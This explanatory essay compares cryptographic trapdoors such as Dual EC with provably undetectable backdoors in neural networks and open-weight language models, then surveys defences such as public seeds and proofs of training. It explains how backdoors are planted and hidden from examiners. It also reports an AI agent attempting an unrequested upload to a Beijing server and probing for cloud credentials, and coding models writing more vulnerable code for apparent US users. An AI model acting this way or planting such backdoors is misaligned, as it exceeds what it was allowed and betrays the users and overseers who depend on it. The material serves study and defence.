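To get a loan approved, the attacker signs the application together with the desired answer and writes the signature into digits of the application that hardly matter. An examiner who can only submit inputs would see no difference unless she submitted a valid signature, and without the signing key she would have to forge one. Reading the network does not help her forge it. Watching the attacker use the backdoor does not help either, because a secure signature scheme must resist forgery even by someone who has seen many signed messages.

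The check itself is much easier to find, because an examiner with the weights can look for the part of the network that verifies signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that one type of signature check fits into a four-layer network, so a deeper network can include it without extra layers. They suggest this would look more natural but do not prove it would hide the check.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the error. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, and in most natural versions a small change to the check's weights doesn't affect the output, so training doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that running three copies of a network side by side and taking a majority vote protects the whole network in this way. Changing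 one weight affects only one copy, which the other two outvote. This version would be less stealthy, since a client who tried to train the network further would notice that nothing changed.

### A secret direction in the random weights

The white-box undetectable backdoor applies to a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. An input x is a list of d numbers. The trainer draws m random lists g₁, …, gₘ of the same length from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and a random shift bᵢ for each. Write g·x for the result of multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding up the products. The classifier is

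h(x) = the sign of w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Each cosine is a feature. Training chooses only the output weights w₁, …, wₘ and never changes the random lists or the shifts.

A dishonest trainer first picks a secret key k, which is also a list of d numbers. She then draws the random lists from a slightly different distribution, in which every g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as −0.5 or 1.5. She does everything else honestly. To change the answer for an input x, she submits x + k. Since g·(x + k) = g·x + g·k, this shifts every cosine by half a period, give or take some whole periods, and

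cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt).

Every feature changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

In a small example, two features have no shifts and output weights of 1, and k = (1, 1). The input is x = (1, 0), so the altered input is x + k = (2, 1).

| g | g·k | g·x | Feature for x | g·(x + k) | Feature for x + k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1.2) | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.309 | 1.8 | 0.309 |
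| (0.1, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.809 | 0.6 | −0.809 |
| Sum | | | 0.5 | | −0.5 |

The answer changes from +1 to −1. It would also flip with any other output weights, unless they made the sum zero, so the trainer can choose the weights by any method, including one designed to make the classifier robust. In the real construction, the values of g·k are only approximately half-integers, so the proof has to assume that the sum is never too close to zero. The key can also change a much smaller share of the input, such as 100 entries out of a million.

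An examiner who knew k could spot the backdoor immediately. The values of g·k spread out smoothly with honest weights, but with backdoored weights they cluster in thin layers around the half-integers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". An honest feature has about a 2% chance of landing within 0.01 of a half-integer, and the chance that 100 honest features all do so is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. Without k, the examiner would have to find the one direction in d dimensions along which the layers appear.

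Detecting the backdoored layers amounts to solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved that anyone who could solve it efficiently could also use a quantum computer to find approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that, and new post-quantum standards such as ML-KEM rely on the difficulty of related lattice problems. The assumption behind the backdoor is therefore credible, though unproven.

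Revealing the random numbers does not help the examiner, because they are the lists g₁, …, gₘ, which she can already read among the weights. In the loan example, Snoogle could give the bank a valid mathematical proof that it had run the agreed program on the agreed data with exactly these numbers. The bank would also need some assurance about how Snoogle had drawn the numbers, which certified randomness would provide.

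Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network whose hidden layer replaces negative values with zero. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this backdoor has a weaker guarantee. An examiner's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but is not negligible in the strict sense.

### Comparison with the cryptographic cases

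The four questions from the beginning bring out how these constructions differ from the cryptographic ones:

| | Does a trapdoor exist? | Does anyone hold its key? | Can inspection settle either point? | Can an outsider take it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETUP | Yes, if the device contains the attacker's public key | Very probably its maker | Existence, but only by opening the device | By replacing the public key |
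| Dual EC | Always | Disputed | Existence only | By replacing Q |
| Trapdoored prime | Only if the designer built it in | The designer, if it exists | Neither | By replacing the prime |
| Signature check | Yes, if the network contains a verification key | Very probably the trainer | Existence, but only by reading the weights | By replacing the verification key |
| Random features | Only if the trainer built it in | The trainer, if it exists | Neither | By seeing one input before and after the change |

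The signature check resembles a SETUP. In both, the outputs look normal, and anyone who reads the implementation can find the attacker's public key but cannot use the backdoor. Both also share the weakness that the intruder at Juniper exploited. Someone who can alter the neural network can replace the verification key with their own and take control of the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues use this substitution as a step in proving that triggered inputs do not help an observer make new ones.

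Dual EC is an imperfect precedent for the random-feature backdoor. In Dual EC, a number d linking the points P and Q exists however the NSA chose them, so people could argue only about whether anyone knew d. With random features, the trapdoor itself may not exist. By a rough count, honestly generated weights almost never have a short key that puts every feature near a half-integer. If a network has such a key, somebody almost certainly planted it and knew the key when they did.

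Trapdoored primes are a closer match to the backdoored network, because in both cases an examiner cannot tell whether a secret exists. The evidence that the secret is undetectable is stronger for the network, because a good enough test for random-feature backdoors would also solve the underlying lattice problem, whereas someone may still find a better test for primes.

The secret is much easier to lose once the trainer uses it, since anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can get k by subtracting one from the other. He can then use the backdoor himself and prove to everyone that it exists by computing g·k for each feature. An eavesdropper who watched the holder of d decrypt traffic for years, though, would learn nothing about d. A random-feature backdoor is harder for an outsider to re-key. The intruder at Juniper only had to replace the 32 bytes of Q, but here an outsider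 would have to change every random list in the network, because the key affects all of them.

It is also doubtful whether the random-feature key gives its holder any exclusive power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that, in this type of network, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides. This undermines the argument by Goldwasser and colleagues that backdoored inputs, unlike ordinary adversarial examples, require the key. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands, and nobody can efficiently extract k from the weights, since k would reveal the backdoor. But attackers do not need k to fool the classifier, whereas outsiders have no known way to recover the Dual EC generator's state without d.

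The holder of a model's key k also has to take more risks than the holder of d, who only has to eavesdrop. Using k means submitting an altered input and having the model act on it. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) found no trace of the backdoor with standard statistical tests, but they tested only small sizes that nobody has shown to be secure. They also warn that repeated use could leave a pattern in a log of inputs.

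### Undetectable compared with what?

A SETUP imitates a cryptosystem whose public specification makes clear what the outputs should look like. Random Fourier features also have a specification, since honest weights are known to come from the normal distribution. Most networks in use have no such specification. Their weights come from a long training process that depends on the data, the program and many choices by engineers, and nobody can write down how likely each possible result was. Without an agreed honest distribution, "indistinguishable from honest training" has no exact meaning.

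Bogdanov and colleagues get around this for some deep networks by putting the backdoor in a part that training does not change. The first layer must have random weights, compress n inputs into a much smaller number m of outputs, and stay fixed. The later layers can train freely, provided that small changes in their input never produce very large changes in their output, or the reverse. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

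The trainer's key is a list z of ones and minus ones that the first layer maps almost to zero, so adding z to an input hardly changes the output. This backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output, whereas the one for random features makes two similar inputs produce different outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about lattices, that nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

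Bogdanov and colleagues show that even an examiner with unlimited computing power has an advantage over guessing of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of inputs and m the number of outputs. For a million inputs and a thousand outputs, that is about 0.03. They describe an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage, so the backdoor is slightly detectable by the strict cryptographic standard. In a small experiment with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted key produced a value of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best value three other algorithms found without it was 0.03. This is good evidence that the key is hard to find, but the experiment used such a strong key that the proof of undetectability no longer applies.

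This is a better parallel to Dual EC than the 2022 construction. Honest first layers also have lists like z, at least up to the strength that the proof covers. The trainer has an advantage because she chose z before drawing the weights, just as a designer could choose d before publishing P and Q. An examiner can be confident that a suitable list exists without knowing whether anyone knows it. The parallel ends when the trainer uses the key, because comparing one input before and after the change reveals z.

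For other networks, researchers have had to choose which honest model to compare the backdoored one with. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove undetectability for already trained image classifiers, but their honest model has random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that training does not naturally produce such noisy weights. A buyer who expects ordinary weights might therefore find the noise itself suspicious. Eggen and colleagues work with ordinary trained classifiers, but they only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable.

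*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, the 2024 follow-up, covers a wider class of models. It relies on obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the known methods are far too slow for practical use, and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer would have good reason to ask why a model contained such circuits.

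### Backdoors planted through labels

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko's theorem of October 2026 concerns attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. These label-only attackers cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct any rule they do plant. The theorem does not, however, give her a way to detect that a backdoor exists. To test whether a new input is a trigger, she trains her own model in the same way and checks whether it misbehaves on that input.

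Hiding a secret key in the weights does not change this, because information about the key can reach the weights only through the same labels.

Kaneko's main experiment used lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker's secret was a list of 16 multipliers. An input counted as a trigger if the sum of the products, after division by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512. In the easy version one multiplier was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended on a single secret position. In the hard version all 16 were random. The table gives the range across the four language models after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%:

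| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's accuracy on new inputs | 85–93% | 48–51% |
| Attacker's accuracy on the training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised most of the training examples without learning to classify new ones. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the hard rule to be secure against every algorithm, so this experiment shows a limit of the usual training method. The theorem does not depend on the experiment. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. The attacker's average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

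The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. Kaneko tested whether the defender could get them from the model itself, using an existing tool that searches for likely triggers. In this test, the backdoor's rule was that the input had to contain all of several secret strings. The defender could reliably reconstruct rules with up to eight strings, though with three or more she generally needed more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts had not succeeded after 10,000 examples. A backdoor planted through labels is thus more like InterBase's password than like Dual EC, because someone who has seen it used enough can learn it, though it may be hard to guess.

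Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who use a secret key to design the training inputs themselves, or who influence the model in some other way. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights so that outsiders could not trigger the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues note that this backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone who can read the weights. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues found that defending against backdoors can be easier than learning when both sides have limited computing power, but is impossible for types of function rich enough to support obfuscation.

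## Downloaded language models: what buyers can and cannot establish

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained weights. A company that does so has every number in the model but no explanation of what each one does, which is roughly the position of the examiner in the undetectability proofs. Many of the most popular open-weight models come from China, and in November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on them.

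### Who supplies the models and who uses them

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year before March 2026. The figure appears in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a post by Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the Chinese developers.

The House committees spent seven months examining three American companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and an assistant based on one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer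 identified the Moonshot model.

In the foreword to the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen expect the models to be harder to trace, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

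Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies immediately commented. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, agreed with the chairmen and said that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

Critics had objected before the report came out. *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups wrote to the US government to oppose restrictions. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Global Times, another Chinese state newspaper, quotes industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven. US agencies had also accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. *China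 dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. These objections are mostly about cost, motives and copying. The startups and the ministry would probably have taken the same positions whether or not any of the models contained a backdoor.

### Four different worries

Public arguments about these models often mix up four worries that call for different evidence:

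| Worry | What would go wrong | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | The model behaves normally until an input fits a secret rule | Search for triggers, but no search can rule one out |
| Biased or censored answers | The model refuses or slants certain topics | Ask about those topics and compare other models |
| Ordinary insecurity | The model writes careless code or helps attackers | Run standard security tests |
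| Data sent abroad | Customers' data reach a foreign company | Run the model on her own servers and restrict its network access |

Only the planted trigger is a backdoor in the sense used for Dual EC. The worry about data depends mainly on how a company uses the model. A Chinese developer receives the data if the company sends questions to the developer's online service, but normally receives nothing if the company runs the weights on its own servers. The House committees agreed that running the weights this way greatly reduces the risk. But companies increasingly use models as agents that can run commands, and an agent can send data wherever the network allows.

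Government evaluations mostly test what the models can do and whether they help attackers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best models. CAISI had earlier tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and NIST reported that it was only modestly better than an older DeepSeek model.

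CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then jointly tested Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

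Safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that refused about 95% of harmful requests until somebody spent an estimated $4,400 altering it. It then refused 3% to 6% of them.

These are good reasons for hospitals and banks to worry about hackers who use such models, but a buyer can learn very little from them about whether her own copy contains a trigger. A benchmark would expose a trigger only if a test question happened to fit its secret rule.

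### Worse code for American users

Some Chinese models seem to write less secure code when told that an American organisation wants it. The American consultancy Booz Allen (2026) tested four Chinese coding models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. The testers kept each task the same and changed only a phrase in the instructions, using 27 phrases that combined a type of organisation, such as a defence contractor or a power company, with a country.

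Simis' summary, *What's in America's Code?*, reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for users who appeared to work for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities, some of them disguised. All four models also refused between 8% and 80% of tasks that were politically sensitive in Beijing. In October, Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (2026) gave a much smaller figure for Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when written for a US defence contractor. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

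Since only the phrase changed, the trials are reasonable evidence that the phrase affected the code. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the testers split the 2,800 trials among five models, about 560 each, and then among tasks and phrases.

The trials also don't show why the phrase mattered. Somebody at Alibaba may have trained the model to sabotage American customers. Or training the model to refuse politically sensitive requests may have made it less careful with related ones, or it may have learned from examples in which American government code was poor. Booz Allen would need to test more American models to show that the effect is limited to Chinese ones.

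If this was sabotage, it was crudely designed, because anyone can type "US defense contractor" and compare the results, and anyone who finds a flaw in the finished code can exploit it. Vulnerable software is a problem for a customer whether or not the flaws were deliberate, and she can review the code for them without determining what Alibaba intended.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

A second incident looked more like spying. In October 2026, Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a routine task from a Microsoft benchmark. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. The model then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server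 in Beijing, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, which blocked the upload.

This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a second run of the same prompt produced a normal rule. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a buyer would need about 300,000 test calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But Cohere calculated that a service running 10 million agent turns a week could produce up to 100 such calls.

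Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model tried to contact the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere considered this an attempt to obtain credentials but could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

The security company Check Point used a similar method in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the command 64 times, starting just before the model named a destination. The model named 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). A spy would probably have had the data sent somewhere he could collect it. The result fits the view of researchers quoted by TechCrunch, who thought a quirk of training more likely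 than espionage (Bot Mutiny, *Cohere*, 2026).

Wes points out that the replays begin after the model has started to run a command, so they show that the destination varies but not why the model began an upload that nobody had requested. He concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor". Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

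### How well trigger detection works

One of the existing tools for finding triggers worked in Kaneko's experiments when the secret rule was simple. Real buyers have a harder task because they do not know whether there is a trigger or what it would do.

Buyers who train a model further can also strengthen a backdoor already in it. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on poisoned examples that taught them to consult an outside service controlled by the attacker. At first the attack succeeded only 0–0.2% of the time. The models then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Because the attacker's service gave correct answers, consulting it earned high scores, and the models learned to do it more often. The attack's success rate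 rose to 40–98% on inputs like those used in the reinforcement learning, and to 13–30% on other inputs.

Nobody had tampered with the reinforcement learning, so a company could test a downloaded model, find nothing, and then unknowingly activate the backdoor through its own training. Zhang also asked AI auditors to look for the behaviour. Even after repeated improvements to their instructions, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct.

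Low figures of this kind are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. More than nine in ten flagged models would be clean, so a buyer whose model was flagged would need another way to confirm the trigger.

Switching off an unknown backdoor is no easier. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal signals while it runs. A pattern based on general questions about hidden behaviour worked no better than random patterns. One based on the trigger worked better, but a buyer would not know the trigger.

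The supplier may also be a stranger. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered them to stop refusing requests. Most were uploaded by individuals, any of whom could have added a backdoor at the same time. Microsoft's security researchers warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned training data or poisoned copies of a model can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. In November 2026, researchers showed that AI agents can plant backdoors by editing a model's weights.

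### What the lack of a proven case is worth

Nobody appears to have publicly shown that the developer of a major released model deliberately planted a trigger in it. Security companies do announce backdoors in open-weight models, as The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) illustrates. Such an announcement would implicate a major developer only if it included evidence that the developer itself had planted the backdoor. The House report warns that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is a reason for caution but does not identify a backdoor. The report has a classified annex, so the chairmen may know more than they have published.

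The lack of a publicly known case is some evidence against simple triggers, because thousands of people run, retrain and examine the popular models, and one of them might find such a trigger by chance. A developer that releases a backdoored model also takes a lasting risk, because it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who learns the trigger years later can still demonstrate the backdoor.

The lack of a public case is much weaker evidence against a well-hidden trigger, because current tests would probably miss it. Buyers therefore have to consider what a trigger could do in their own systems. It would be of little use to an attacker in a model that only summarises customers' calls and has no network access. The danger is much greater if the model writes software for the military or runs commands in a power company's network. In those cases, a buyer can reasonably refuse a model even without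 proof that anything is wrong with it.

### American suppliers and secret loyalties

A buyer cannot rule out a trigger in an American model either. Zhang's attack worked on models from both countries. Many leading American models are also available only as online services, so a buyer cannot examine the weights as she could with a downloaded model. The supplier could also change the model or give one customer a different version, and she would have no copy to compare.

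Foreign buyers have their own reasons to distrust American models, since the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG for decades and the NSA probably kept the key to Dual EC. An American brand also does not establish where a model came from. Anysphere's customers could not tell from the product's name that it was built on a Chinese model.

Another fear is that a company's leaders, or a single employee with access to training, could give a model a secret loyalty, making it favour a particular person or organisation over its users. If the loyalty needed a secret phrase to activate it, it would be an ordinary backdoor with an unusual purpose. It might also operate all the time through many small choices, with no trigger to find.

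Zhang demonstrated something like this on a small scale. The attacker's service gave the models preferences, such as for a particular brand, which remained even when the models no longer consulted the service. A constant preference is easier to test for than a trigger, but the tester has to think of comparing the right brands. If a model should choose each of two brands half the time and instead chooses one 52% of the time, the tester would need roughly 5,000 answers to have a good chance of noticing.

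Juniper's experience shows why one person is a plausible threat. An intruder changed 32 bytes of a constant, and the company shipped the altered code for three years, although its engineers could read the source. An AI developer's staff would find it harder to notice a malicious change among billions of weights that none of them can explain. But nobody appears to have publicly documented a secret loyalty in a major American model, and the difficulty of detecting one is not evidence that one exists.

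A buyer can still reasonably trust suppliers to different degrees. For instance, she may be able to sue an American company, or she may work for a government that China has more reason to spy on. These are judgments about motives and legal remedies, not results of examining a model.

### Comparison with what was known about Dual EC in 2007

The evidence against Dual EC in 2007 was much more specific than the evidence against any of these models. Shumow and Ferguson had shown exactly how a backdoor would work, and their main uncertainty was whether anybody held the key.

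Nobody has identified a comparable mechanism in Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi. To match the 2007 evidence, a researcher would need to find an input, or a part of the weights, that reliably makes a released model do something harmful, and others would need to be able to repeat the demonstration. Booz Allen's trials come closest because others can reuse the phrases, but the trials found differences in averages, which have several innocent explanations. Cohere repeated the prompt but could not reproduce the original upload.

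The situation today is more like that of 1996, when Young and Yung showed that a sealed chip such as Capstone could hide a backdoor, without claiming that it did. Researchers have now shown that language models can hide backdoors too. Their demonstrations are not evidence against any particular supplier, just as Young and Yung's designs were not proof that the NSA had rigged Capstone.

Acting on suspicion is also harder now. In 2007, most users could avoid Dual EC by choosing one of three much faster generators in the same standard. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking that the House committees used, behind six Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, built into a larger system, might take six months to replace.

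## Ways to make a supplied algorithm or model checkable

Inspection often cannot reveal a well-hidden backdoor, so cryptographers have looked for ways to prevent suppliers from planting one, or to make one useless even if nobody finds it. Most of these methods have counterparts for AI models, and those counterparts share many of the same weaknesses.

### Constants from a public rule

A nothing-up-my-sleeve number is a constant that a designer derives by a simple, public rule to show that nobody chose it for a hidden purpose. For example, the hash function SHA-256 takes 64 of its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. Anyone can recalculate these constants, and the designers could not choose the digits of a cube root.

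But the designers did choose the rule. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) worked out how much freedom that gives. They imagined a saboteur who secretly knows a weakness in some elliptic curves and wants one of those curves in a standard. Even a strict rule, like the one the industry group Brainpool used to derive its curves, leaves many small decisions open, such as which mathematical constant to start from, how many digits to use, which hash function to apply and how to number the failed attempts. Twenty decisions with two defensible answers each give 2²⁰ rules, about a million, and each rule produces its own curve. The saboteur can try all the rules in private and publish one that produces a weak curve.

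To demonstrate this, they published a curve derived from the cosine of 1. They explained that earlier designers had used e, π/4 and the sine of 1, and that they had switched to a newer hash function for extra security. Each decision sounded reasonable, but they had searched for a curve with the hexadecimal digits BADA55 in one of its coefficients, and this one had them. They concluded that a saboteur could exploit a weakness affecting one curve in a million under rules like Brainpool's, and one in 100,000 under a stricter proposal from Microsoft.

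According to Bernstein and Lange's *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), if a fraction ε of curves is weak and a designer can choose among N curves, the chance that at least one of the N is weak is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If one curve in a million is weak and the designer can choose among a million, that chance is about 63%.

This only matters if some curves already have a secret weakness. It would not have helped the NSA plant a trapdoor in Dual EC. Even with a million hashed values of Q to choose from, the NSA would still have had to solve a discrete logarithm problem for one of them. That is as hard as solving a single given problem, because anyone can disguise one problem as a million random-looking ones. The public rule that the NSA rejected would therefore have protected users even if the NSA had written it.

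The counterpart for models is a public random seed for training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters from a single published seed, 42. Their program calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every computer gets the same ones. Programmers often pick 42 as a joke, so it is believable that nobody chose it for its effects. But 0, 1 and 1234 would raise no more suspicion, so a supplier could train a model with each and keep the one she preferred. That would take a lot of computing for Open-1B, which took 28 days to train on 48 processors, but little for a small loan classifier.

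A supplier who publishes a seed and uses a standard generator can no longer shape the weights around a key of her own. Trying many seeds would not help her plant the random-feature backdoor either, because honestly generated weights almost never have a usable key. She could still look for a seed that produces a favourable decision for one borderline applicant. The buyer can prevent this by choosing the seed after the supplier has fixed the data and the program.

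### Random numbers that nobody controls alone

In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin by telephone. Alice picks 0 or 1 and sends Bob a commitment, which, like a sealed envelope, hides her choice and prevents her from changing it later. Bob announces his own bit. Alice then opens the commitment, and they XOR the two bits. The result is random if either of them chose at random. But Alice learns the result first and can hang up if she doesn't like it.

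Cryptographers have used the same idea to generate RSA keys. In *Public-Key Generation with Verifiable Randomness*, Blazy, Towa and Vergnaud trace this approach to KEGVER, a 2002 protocol by Ari Juels and Jorge Guajardo. It is designed to let a user prove that she generated her key at random, without revealing the key. Bad randomness is a problem even without sabotage. Blazy and colleagues cite a finding that 0.5% of RSA keys on the internet shared prime factors with other keys.

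Corrigan-Gibbs, Mu and colleagues (2013), in *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation*, developed a later protocol of this kind. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The user's device picks secret random numbers x and y and sends commitments to an outside authority.
2. The authority replies with its own random numbers, x′ and y′.
3. The device searches upwards from x + x′ for a prime p, and from y + y′ for a prime q. It sends n = pq and the distances it had to move.
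4. The device proves that n is the product of these two numbers. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the authority without revealing anything else.

Suppose the device picks 30 and 40, and the authority sends 27 and 45. The sums are 57 and 85, the next primes are 59 and 89, and their product n is 5,251. The authority sees that the device added 2 and 4 to the sums but does not learn either prime.

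This defeats Young and Yung's RSA attack, because the device can no longer calculate its primes from a hidden message. It could still leak a few bits by skipping some primes, or by restarting until it generated a key that encoded those bits. The commitments and proofs also contain random numbers from the device, which could hide the key in those numbers if the attacker can see them. The protocol made RSA key generation 1.7 times slower on a home router, a modest slowdown for something a device does rarely.

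For models, Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to certify the random numbers used in training. The simplest is for the buyer to supply them. The supplier can instead prove that she drew them properly, but this is harder to arrange because the proof has to rest on a source of randomness that she did not control. The third way is for a group of servers to generate them by coin flipping, which works if at least one server is honest and suits a model with many buyers who would not trust one another's numbers. With any of these methods, the supplier must also prove that she used the certified numbers in training.

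### Proving that training followed the recipe

A supplier can do this with a zero-knowledge proof. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, explain that existing protocols prove that a particular algorithm produced the model from committed data and a random seed. The supplier rewrites the training as a huge set of equations and proves that she knows numbers satisfying them all. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is slow because the proof must account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

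These fine-tuning proofs cover a method that trains a small add-on while the original model stays fixed. They don't cover the original model's training, so that model could already contain a backdoor.

If the supplier publishes everything, an auditor can instead repeat the training and compare the results. This is difficult on ordinary computers because they round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of addition in every sum in Open-1B's training. They also published a fingerprint of the result after each of its 80,957 steps, so that many auditors can share the checking. Together, the auditors need to check every step, because checking a random 1% gives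 only a 1% chance of catching a single altered step.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) save work by recording fingerprints throughout training and repeating only a random selection of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, a supplier who alters 500 steps has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, but one who alters a single step will probably go undetected. Their practical version also assumes that the supplier cannot copy or alter the scrambled program that makes the records.

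*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more limited proof, of how well a model scores on an auditor's test. The supplier commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test, and so cannot adjust the model to suit it. This helps check advertised abilities, but it would reveal a hidden trigger only if the test happened to include that trigger.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
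|---|---|---|
| Proof of each fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| Repeating every step | 1.61 billion | Training costs about 5 times as much, plus the auditors' work |
| Fingerprints and occasional repeats | 2.02 billion | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long |
| Proof of a test score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on a text of 512 word-pieces |

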